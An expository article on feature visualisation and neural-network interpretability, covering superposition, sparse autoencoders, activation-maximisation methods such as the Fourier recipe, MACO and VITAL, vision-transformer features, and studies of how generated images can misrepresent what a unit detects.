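# Feature visualisation and the interpretability of neural networks across images, text and other data

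## Networks, features and the ways of explaining them

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks that uses an optimisation procedure to generate an image, or some other input, that strongly activates one chosen part of a network. It belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. The field exists because nobody specifies what a network's intermediate results represent. Programmers choose the network's structure and training procedure, and training then sets its millions or billions of numerical weights. The best-known visualisations come from networks that classify photographs, but researchers now apply related methods to language models and to networks for sound, proteins and medical records.

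### Layers, units and activations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in a layer's output is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations of a layer with *d* neurons as one point in a *d*-dimensional activation space. "Activation" can mean either a single neuron's value or the whole list of values.

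Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small filter of weights at every position in the image. The outputs of one filter across all positions form a channel, and "unit" here means either a single neuron or a channel. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. Some of its filters can be understood by looking at their weights. For example, in the 5-by-5 block of weights that links an early curve detector to a later one, the positive weights lie along a curve.

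A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments in text and usually square patches in images. A typical vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches. The network turns each token into a list of numbers. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and ordinary layers of neurons, which process each position separately. Each layer adds its results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream.

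### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as an edge at a certain angle, a dog's snout, or the fact that a sentence is in French. In the simplest case, one unit responds to one feature. Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that fire for curves of one orientation. They supported this with seven kinds of evidence, including a set of hand-written weights that largely reproduced the units' behaviour. Other units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. One unit in the same network fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, and no subtler property that they share.

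Cases like this suggest looking beyond single units. A direction in activation space is a list of weights, one for each unit in the layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products gives a reading along that direction, and a single unit is the special case with weight 1 on itself and 0 on everything else. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions of this kind. In symbols, the activation *h* for an input *x* is approximately

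h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + fₙ(x)·wₙ

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature *i* in the input and wᵢ is its direction. Only this last step is linear; getting from pixels to "dog's snout" takes many non-linear layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave a reason to expect the format. Every layer begins with weighted sums, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

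Researchers have not settled how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version faces counterexamples, as some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) offers a partial defence, with results in which such circles emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional. The weak version is hard to refute, and tests of it depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy in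 one of the middle layers rose to 99%.

Researchers also disagree about whether a feature must make sense to people. Elhage and colleagues considered requiring this, but worried that it would exclude properties that ought to count, such as a chemical structure nobody yet understands that AlphaFold might use to predict how proteins fold. They instead treated features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adopt a formulation in which every direction aligns with a concept that humans can interpret. A feature is legible here if a person who has seen an explanation of it can predict its response to new inputs. The narrower formulation makes legibility part of the hypothesis, so a network full of useful but illegible features would count as evidence against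 it, whereas the broader definition leaves legibility to be tested for each feature.

### Three features in two units

A layer with *n* units can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more than *n* features by using directions that overlap.

In this example, a layer has two units and represents three features: A (the picture contains a car), B (a cat) and C (printed text). Each feature has a direction of length 1. The directions point at 30, 150 and 270 degrees, so every pair is 120 degrees apart. The table shows the two units' activations when various features are present at strength 1, and the values a later layer gets by projecting those activations onto each feature's direction.

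| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Along A | Along B | Along C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 is positive for both cars and cats, so anyone who studied it alone would conclude that it is polysemantic. The readings along the three feature directions are much cleaner. When only one feature is present, its own direction gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, and a ReLU removes this interference by setting negative values to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same 120-degree arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and note that a feature of any strength is recovered exactly if it is the only one active.

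The scheme becomes less accurate when two features are present. If a picture contains a car and a cat, each gets a reading of 0.5, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears from the reading. When all three features are present at equal strength, the units are at zero, as they would be for an empty picture, so no method of reading them can tell the two cases apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show the same problem with colours. When red, green and blue are stored in two dimensions, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point. If at most two of the three colours are present at once, each point again corresponds to a single colour. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs.

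Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained very small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and the researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The geometry is more favourable in large layers, however, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The Welch bound sets a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. For three directions in two dimensions the limit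 is 0.5, which the example attains; for 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions it is about 0.04.

Superposition is only one explanation of polysemantic units. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles, one per unit, and then rotate both by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, although the directions do not overlap and nothing is in superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the training objective favours polysemantic units. Suppose a language model has one on-off neuron and must handle four mutually exclusive features, each indicating a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, and designing networks without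 superposition would not make their units interpretable.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that estimates them from recorded activations. For an activation vector *x*, its encoder computes a strength for each candidate feature:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

This has the same form as the reading in the worked example, a weighted sum followed by a cut-off at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

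x̂ = b_d + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

The vectors dᵢ, each of length 1, are the feature directions. Training adjusts them, together with the encoder weights Wₑ and the offsets b_d and bₑ, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features, so that most strengths end up at zero for any one input. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Many later designs change the second part, for instance by keeping only the *k* largest strengths. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They preferred this simple encoder to more powerful algorithms partly because a stronger one might extract features from the activations that the network itself has no means of reading.

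These equations do not require the directions to be understandable to people. A direction that tracks a statistical regularity with no name does as well as one that tracks cats, as long as it is rarely active and helps to reconstruct the activations. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that, in image models, having many nearly perpendicular, sparsely used directions is at most a necessary condition for concepts that people recognise, so whether people can understand the directions must be tested separately. A low training loss also does not show that the SAE has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well while splitting one of those features into several.

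### Other ways of explaining a network

Feature visualisation explains a unit or direction by generating an input that strongly activates it. The target can be one neuron, a channel, a whole layer, an output category or any combination of units. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article in the online journal Distill, found that even random directions often gave interpretable pictures, though less often than single units did. An alternative is to search a dataset for top-activating examples, the real inputs that activate the unit most. If every top photograph for a unit shows a snowboarder, it is unclear whether the unit responds to the board or to the snow. A generated image can help, because the procedure adds whatever raises the activation and isn't driven to add things that merely appear alongside the cause. But it usually shows one extreme case, whereas a dataset also contains moderate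 ones and may reveal a second, unrelated kind of input that activates the unit.

Attribution maps, or saliency maps, mark the parts of a single input that mattered for an activation or an output, such as the pixels that led a classifier to label a photograph "dog". The explanation applies only to that photograph. Attribution is called "feature visualization" in some older papers, which can confuse readers.

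To build a probe, a researcher labels a set of inputs, records the network's activations on them, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, as in the Othello experiments. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. Shi and colleagues calculate a case in which two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. The best linear probe never explains more than half of the variation in either feature, while a decoder with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer.

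A concept vector is a direction that researchers compute for a concept they have named in advance, typically from contrasting examples. For instance, they might subtract the average activation on English sentences from the average on French ones. They can use the vector to measure the concept in new inputs, or add it to the activations to steer the network's behaviour. But if the French sentences happen to be mostly about food, the vector will partly represent food. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) connects this kind of contamination with superposition. Probes and concept vectors can find only what somebody thought to look for. An SAE doesn't have this limit, but the directions it finds are unnamed, so someone has to work out what each one means.

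### Legible, faithful and useful

An explanation of a feature can be legible, faithful or useful, and these qualities are easily confused. It is legible if people can apply it to new inputs. It is faithful if it matches what the network computes, which even a convincing explanation may fail to do. It is useful if it helps with a stated task, such as detecting an error or changing a model's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, draws much the same distinctions and adds a fourth outcome, whether a method recovers a known underlying structure where one is available for comparison.

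In practice, an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. The complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could predict anything by reading it. A label based on a unit's ten strongest examples is legible but may be wrong about the other inputs that activate the unit. The least obvious case is an edit that works for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues analyse a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which a direction has two components. The first correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output, and the second affects the output but is normally dormant. Editing along the combined direction carries the signal from the first component to the second, which changes the answer by a route the network did not use before the edit. The direction is therefore useful for controlling the network, but it gives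 a misleading account of how the unedited network computes its answer.

Ablation, which means removing a feature to see what changes, can lead to the opposite error. A network may hold the same information in several places, so removing a feature it uses can leave the output unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a feature's label weak if it consists only of selected examples that activate the feature. At a minimum, they ask that the label predict activations on unseen inputs, including inputs that should not activate the feature. They consider the evidence stronger if the label's predictions also hold for near-misses that would activate a similar feature.

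## Generating an image that a feature responds to

Feature visualisation uses an optimisation procedure called activation maximisation, which adjusts a single image until the chosen unit or direction responds strongly to it. The network's weights, which were adjusted during training to suit a fixed set of images, stay unchanged.

### The basic procedure

The researcher first chooses a target, which is some number a(x) that the network computes from an image x. For a neuron, this is its activation at one position in the image, and for a channel it is the sum over all positions. For a direction in activation space, it is the reading along that direction, as in the earlier example with cars and cats. For an output category, it is usually the logit, the raw score the network gives the category before converting scores into probabilities. The search then runs as follows:

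1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and compute a(x).
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on a(x) of a small change to each pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also does this.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a/∂x, where ε is the step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation passes a threshold or a set number of steps has run.

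The activation usually has many local peaks, and this procedure, called gradient ascent, climbs one of them, which may not be the highest.

Researchers disagree about whether to maximise the logit or the probability of an output category. The network computes the probability of category *i* from the logits with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so an image can raise pᵢ just by lowering the logits of the other categories. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising logits produces better-looking images, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, chose logits because a high probability does not guarantee a high score for the category itself. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image optimised for the logit of "hartebeest", an African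 antelope, is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, and that a competing unit can even end up with the higher activation. Such an image shows what activates the unit but may not show what distinguishes it from competing units, a difference that maximising the probability rewards.

### Why the plain version produces noise

Without further constraints, the procedure rarely gives a recognisable picture. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early convolutional classifier. The network labels it a bell pepper, but people see only fine-grained noise.

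A Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, helps to describe this noise. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image, like the shading of a clear sky, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, whereas a network's gradient often has large high-frequency components. *Feature Visualization* does not fully explain this noise, but the network's architecture seems to be part of the cause. Many convolutional networks shrink their layers by moving filters several positions at a time or by pooling neighbouring positions, and the article shows that each of these operations creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The noise also appears to be related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice but the network gives a different label.

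Suppose a unit takes two pixels as input and its activation is a = 3x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (3, −1) everywhere, so with a step size of 0.1, each step up the gradient adds 0.3 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Starting from (0.2, 0.2), the image becomes (0.5, 0.1) and then (0.8, 0), while the activation rises from 0.4 to 1.4 and then 2.4. The activation would keep rising forever, so we need to limit the image. If its length, √(x₁² + x₂²), must be 1, the image with the highest activation is (0.95, −0.32), with an activation of 3.16.

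A two-pixel image has two frequencies. The low one is L = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which measures overall brightness, and the high one is H = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which measures contrast. In these terms the activation is 1.41L + 2.83H, so the unit gives contrast twice the weight of brightness. In the best image, L is 0.45 and H is 0.89. Energy is the square of magnitude, so 80% of this image's energy is high-frequency. The image looks unnatural, although its L and H values are exactly proportional to the unit's weights.

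### Constraints that make the image readable

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009 with very little constraint on the image, and most later work has aimed to constrain it better. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi added a penalty for roughness, Nguyen's group introduced blurring, and Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google introduced random shifts. Nguyen's group began using learned image generators the following year. *Feature Visualization* combined random transformations with a Fourier method in 2017, and later researchers treat its approach as the standard baseline.

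The table applies several constraints to the two-pixel unit. The last row shows the principle of MACO, a more recent method described below.

| Constraint | Best image | Activation | High-frequency share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | (0.95, −0.32) | 3.16 | 80% |
| Length 1 and a penalty of (x₁ − x₂)² | (0.97, 0.26) | 2.64 | 25% |
| Length 1 and random one-pixel shifts | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0% |
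| Magnitudes fixed at L = 0.9, H = 0.1 | (0.71, 0.57) | 1.56 | 1% |

A penalty changes the objective to a(x) − λR(x), where R measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Total variation, a common choice for R, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect, because it shrinks high-frequency waves the most. But real edges also contain high frequencies, so both methods weaken them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces this problem a little.

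Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. In the two-pixel case, a shift that wraps around swaps the pixels. Averaging the unit's responses to the two arrangements, 3x₁ − x₂ and 3x₂ − x₁, gives x₁ + x₂, so its preference for contrast cancels out. In a full-sized image, a small shift puts a fine pattern out of alignment but barely affects a broad shape. The 2017 recipe ran for 2,560 steps, each of which shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

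The same recipe used a Fourier parameterisation, in which the program adjusts the strengths of waves instead of the pixels. It scales the waves so that every frequency starts with equal energy, and removes the correlations between colours. This changes the route to the highest peak without moving the peak itself. In a two-pixel example, the low- and high-frequency strengths can be written as L = 0.9u and H = 0.1v, with gradient ascent adjusting u and v. The low frequency then moves about 40 times as far as the high one at each step, whereas with ordinary pixel steps it moves half as far as the high one. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different peaks. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search was still approaching a peak. But the method also reduced high-frequency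 patterns when the researchers turned the other constraints off.

Even with these constraints, an image for "bell pepper" often contains pieces of several peppers and no whole one. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible reasons, which can't be told apart from the image alone. The network may have learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin. Or it may have learned the whole shape, but adding another patch of skin is easier than assembling a whole pepper when the search changes each pixel separately.

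Generative priors deal with the second possibility. Nguyen's group trained a generator network G to turn a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*, into a realistic image. The search then maximises a(G(h)) by adjusting *h*, so every step changes the image as a whole. The results have natural colours and coherent objects, but a researcher can no longer tell which parts of the picture reflect the network under study and which come from the generator. With a strong enough generator, the search resembles one through real photographs, and it is again unclear whether the unit responds to the snowboard or the snow. All these constraints involve the same trade-off, because a weak one lets in noise and a strong one can add things that the unit ignores.

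Another problem is that runs from different starting noise often end in similar pictures. A diversity term counters this by optimising several images together and penalising similarity between them. *Feature Visualization* measures similarity by comparing which channels in a layer fire together in each image. In one case, a single optimised image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Real examples were broadly consistent with this, including a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. However, the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, and there is no principled way to decide how different the images should be.

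### Fixing the frequencies: MACO

The 2017 recipe works less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used the Fourier recipe to generate ten images per category from a vision transformer trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than the photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that the recipe's boost to low frequencies stops working when a network is very deep, and they report that extra transformations did not fix the problem. Their explanation is plausible, but the measurement does not establish what causes the excess.

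Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), doesn't allow the excess to form. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks and troughs fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, *r* holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. Fel and colleagues chose this division because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly from phase. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to tune a penalty. The method keeps only two random transformations, added noise and cropping. It also averages the gradients already computed during the run to produce a transparency map, which fades out the areas that mattered little.

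With two pixels, each phase is just a plus or minus sign. If the magnitudes are 0.9 and 0.1, choosing plus for both gives the highest activation, 1.56, with the image (0.71, 0.57). This image is nearly uniform and looks natural, but a viewer would conclude that the unit responds mainly to brightness, when it gives contrast twice the weight.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier recipe and an older pixel-based method, using 500 output categories in each of three networks. MACO's images were closer to photographs of the right category, both individually and as a set. Other classifiers also recognised them more often. When the images were made from a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, six other networks recognised 82–97% of MACO's and 20–64% of the Fourier recipe's. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48–84% and 25–62%. MACO also did better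 in the team's study with human participants.

These scores measure realism, not faithfulness. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's two transformations, the images looked less like photographs but activated the target more, with the average logit rising from about 5 to 11.7. They acknowledge that a useful visualisation may have to depart from the natural spectrum, for example to reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant cue. The two-pixel unit is a simple example.

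### Matching real activations: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the generated image until its activations in several layers have roughly the same distribution as those of a set of reference images, instead of maximising the feature's activation. The set typically contains 50 images. For an output category, these are random photographs of that category, and for a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most.

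The program compares the generated image with the reference images by sorting each channel's values. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 9 and 4 at three positions in the generated image, and its sorted values in the reference images average 0, 1 and 5. The program pairs the two sets in order of size, so the targets for the three positions are 0, 5 and 1. The mean squared difference, about 9.7, is added to the total that the program minimises. The channel may be active anywhere in the image, but it should be strongly active about as often as in real images. This discourages the repeated eyes or peppers that earlier methods produce, because repetition creates too many high values.

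Reference images can also bring in irrelevant content, such as the grass behind most photographs of an animal. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, an estimate of how much that activation contributes to the target unit. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces a response back through the layers.

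The table gives the results for ResNet50, a common 50-layer ResNet. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses activation statistics but still optimises the category's logit. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, provided an independent evaluation. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better.

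| Images | Accuracy of ResNet50 | Accuracy of CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

CLIP identified VITAL's images almost as often as it identified real photographs. In a study, 58 people described images in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the right category than their descriptions of images from the other methods. These results show that the images are recognisable, but not that they help anyone predict what a unit will do.

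The low scores for MACO are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that other networks recognised most of its images. The two teams used different versions of ResNet and different settings, and settings can greatly affect the scores. When Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution of MACO's images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the images looked clearer to them, but ResNet50's accuracy fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. They also ran the Fourier recipe with MACO's two transformations instead of its own longer list, which may have lowered the Fourier recipe's scores.

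Görgün and colleagues also compared generated images with photographs for 90 units inside ResNet50, using the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. An image generated by VITAL produced a higher activation than one of these photographs about 56% of the time, against 31% for the Fourier recipe and 26% for MACO, even though the latter two methods try to maximise activation.

Because VITAL uses reference images, its pictures may show more than the network relies on. If the references are photographs of mushrooms, the result will look like a mushroom even if the network uses only part of the mushroom. In the researchers' experiment with the category "agaric", a type of mushroom, the picture showed mainly the cap and its colour when relevance scores were switched on. With the scores off, as in the standard setting for categories, it also showed the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this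 as a trade-off between images that people can interpret and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning. VITAL also struggles with complex scenes, such as those for "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner", and for one vision transformer it failed to produce a clear scorpion or water snake.

### Which parts of a vision transformer give readable images

Visualising features in a vision transformer also requires choosing which part of the network to examine. For every image patch, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the second patch's value the first receives. In the ViT-B/16 model, most lists have 768 entries, but the feed-forward layers, which are ordinary layers of neurons, expand them to 3,072 before compressing them again.

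Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, maximised one vector entry at a time, summed over all patches. They used a total variation penalty, random shifts, random colour changes and noise that faded out over 400 steps. Entries in the expanded feed-forward layer gave readable images, with edges and textures in early layers and whole objects in later ones. Queries, keys and values gave high-frequency patterns that looked similar at every depth. The researchers repeated the feed-forward visualisations on 38 varied transformer models.

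Their explanation is crowding. If the network has to fit many more than 768 features into 768 entries, each entry will respond to a mixture, as in superposition. Some failed examples fit this explanation, since images for the narrow layers were still roughly meaningful early in the network, where there may be fewer features to store. But Ghiasi and colleagues also read the feed-forward entries just after a non-linear function that acts on each entry separately, which encourages features to line up with single entries. Queries and keys don't pass through such a function, so their features may be misaligned with single entries. Misalignment alone can make units look polysemantic, as the earlier example of two rotated features showed. Optimising for directions in the narrow layers, instead of single entries, would help to separate the two explanations.

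Each visualisation came with real images and a map of the patches that activated the entry. One optimised image looked like gravel, and in the matching photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, the gravel patches were active but the lizard's were not. Patches kept such local information until the final layer, which spreads information across the whole image. Real examples are still needed alongside optimised images. For an entry in a transformer trained with captions, the optimised image showed a crowd of people, but the top photographs contained repeated objects of various kinds, so the entry probably responded more to repetition than to people.

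The transformers' images had more detailed backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, which suggested that transformers might make more use of the background when classifying. Ghiasi and colleagues tested this without visualisation by covering the main object in ImageNet photographs and having both kinds of network classify what was left. Transformers scored 28–34% on normalised top-five accuracy, and convolutional networks scored 16–20%.

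Even a good visualisation method produces different-looking images for convolutional networks and transformers. Zhu and Cangelosi applied one Fourier method to three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16, and found the transformer's images more abstract and diffuse. They attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image. The excess of high frequencies that Fel and colleagues measured could also contribute, and comparing the images by eye is not enough to distinguish between these causes.

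Whole images may be the wrong thing to show for features in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on about 6,600 features that researchers extracted with SAEs from every layer of three vision transformers and labelled by hand. Early features often fired on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so a photograph that strongly activated such a feature gave little idea of what to look at. Many early features seemed uninterpretable for this reason until the researchers displayed the most active patches. They report this as an observation from the labelling, without a measured comparison of the two displays.

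The finding concerns real rather than optimised patches, but it suggests a problem for the standard recipes. One of the early features detects L-shaped corners and responds only when the corner lines up with the patch grid, not when it falls across several patches. Random shifts favour patterns that activate a feature in any position, so they would tend to suppress the pattern this feature detects.

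### Neurons in animal visual cortex

Neuroscientists have long searched for preferred stimuli, the images that excite a particular cell. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its primary visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular angle and position. They could test only the images they had prepared, much as a search for top-activating examples is limited to its dataset. Nguyen and colleagues describe activation maximisation as a way to synthesise preferred stimuli for biological neurons as well as artificial ones. The cell's firing rate replaces a(x) in the objective, but experimenters cannot backpropagate through a living brain. They can instead train an artificial network to predict the cell's responses, optimise an image on that network and show it to the animal, or they can use a search method that needs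 only the measured firing rates. A generator network makes such a search more practical, because the search then adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of the roughly 155,000 values in a 227-by-227-pixel colour image. Either way, the experimenter has to confirm the result by recording from the cell, and the generator or the predictive network may still have shaped the image.

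## When a generated image misleads

Suppose feature visualisation produces a dog's face for some unit. Concluding that the unit detects dogs takes three premises:

1. The image activates the unit strongly.
2. It does so for the same reason that natural inputs do.
3. The maximum characterises the rest of the unit's response, including its response to inputs that activate it less.

Any of these can be false even if the picture is easy to recognise.

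### Strong activation

A researcher can run the network on the finished image and compare its activation with those of real inputs. Generated images often activate a unit much more strongly than real ones do, but in the comparison by Görgün and colleagues, images from the Fourier recipe and MACO usually activated a unit less than its top photographs did.

A very high activation isn't necessarily a good sign. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts activity in the human cortex. The paper optimised an image to increase the model's prediction for the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. The image produced about four times the predicted response of a portrait photograph. The researchers caution that the search has found an input that matches the model's internal directions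 better than photographs can, and that the model isn't treating the image as a face in any everyday sense. They compared the image with only one portrait and one line drawing, so the most effective photographs might come closer.

### Similar processing

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the second premise on an ordinary InceptionV1. They studied units in the output layer, where each unit has a known category. If the image generated for "cat" activates the "cat" unit for the same reason a photograph of a cat does, it should also activate the earlier units that respond to paws and other parts of cats.

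They picked ten categories at random and generated ten images for each with the 2017 recipe. For pairs of images, they computed the rank correlation between the activations in each layer, which is 1 if the layer's values are in the same order for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They rescaled the results so that 1 is typical for two photographs from the same category and 0 is typical for two from different categories. For example, if these baselines were 0.3 and 0.2 in some layer, a raw correlation of 0.21 would become 0.1.

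In the first two thirds of the network, the rescaled similarity between generated images and photographs of the same category was close to 0. In these layers, a generated image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose in the last third, but some similarity is expected there because the images were optimised for the final layer. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in its edges and textures. They object to the mismatch in the middle layers, because other researchers describe those layers as responding to parts of objects.

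Unfamiliar content is not enough to explain why generated images fail this test. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs in the same categories, and with NINCO, which contains only objects outside those categories. In both sets, two photographs of the same kind of object were still much more alike than a generated image and a photograph, except in the last few layers. However, generated images may be even further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

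The arrangement of the picture may explain part of the gap. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, so two images with the same parts in different places can get a low score. This also affects pairs of photographs, but many generated images repeat an eye across the whole frame, which photographs rarely do. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing images would help separate the effect of arrangement from other causes of the gap. The experiment also covered only one network and one visualisation method.

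Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison in ResNet50. They projected activations from the layer before the output onto a two-dimensional map for five dog breeds. Real photographs formed five clusters, while the images from Fourier-based methods all fell on a single point away from those clusters. VITAL's images fell in the right clusters, as expected of a method that matches the activations of real images.

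*Feature Accentuation* (2024) tries to keep the processing natural by starting from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. It maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where *h* is the list of activations in an earlier layer. In a version of Geirhos's test, conventional visualisations again did poorly. The accentuated images matched photographs of their category even better than those photographs matched one another. The penalty directly encourages this, so the score is weaker evidence than it would be for a method that did not use hidden activations.

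Accentuation can still mislead. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised "school bus", the procedure added features of a bus, although the original photograph had strongly inhibited that output. They therefore use an attribution map to fade out changes in areas that did not contribute to the original activation. Geirhos and colleagues describe another misleading image that would pass the test. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the visualisation of a unit that detects only grass could show a realistic cow on grass.

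### A unit for dogs and cars

The third premise can fail even when the image activates the unit in a natural way. For example, a unit might have an activation of 10 for each dog face, 9 for each car bonnet and 0 for everything else, in a dataset with 100 dog faces and 10,000 bonnets. If gradient ascent finds the highest peak, it produces a dog. But the dogs contribute only 100 × 10 = 1,000 to the unit's total activation, while the bonnets contribute 10,000 × 9 = 90,000. Bonnets account for about 99% of the unit's activity, yet someone who had seen only the generated image would not expect the unit to respond to them.

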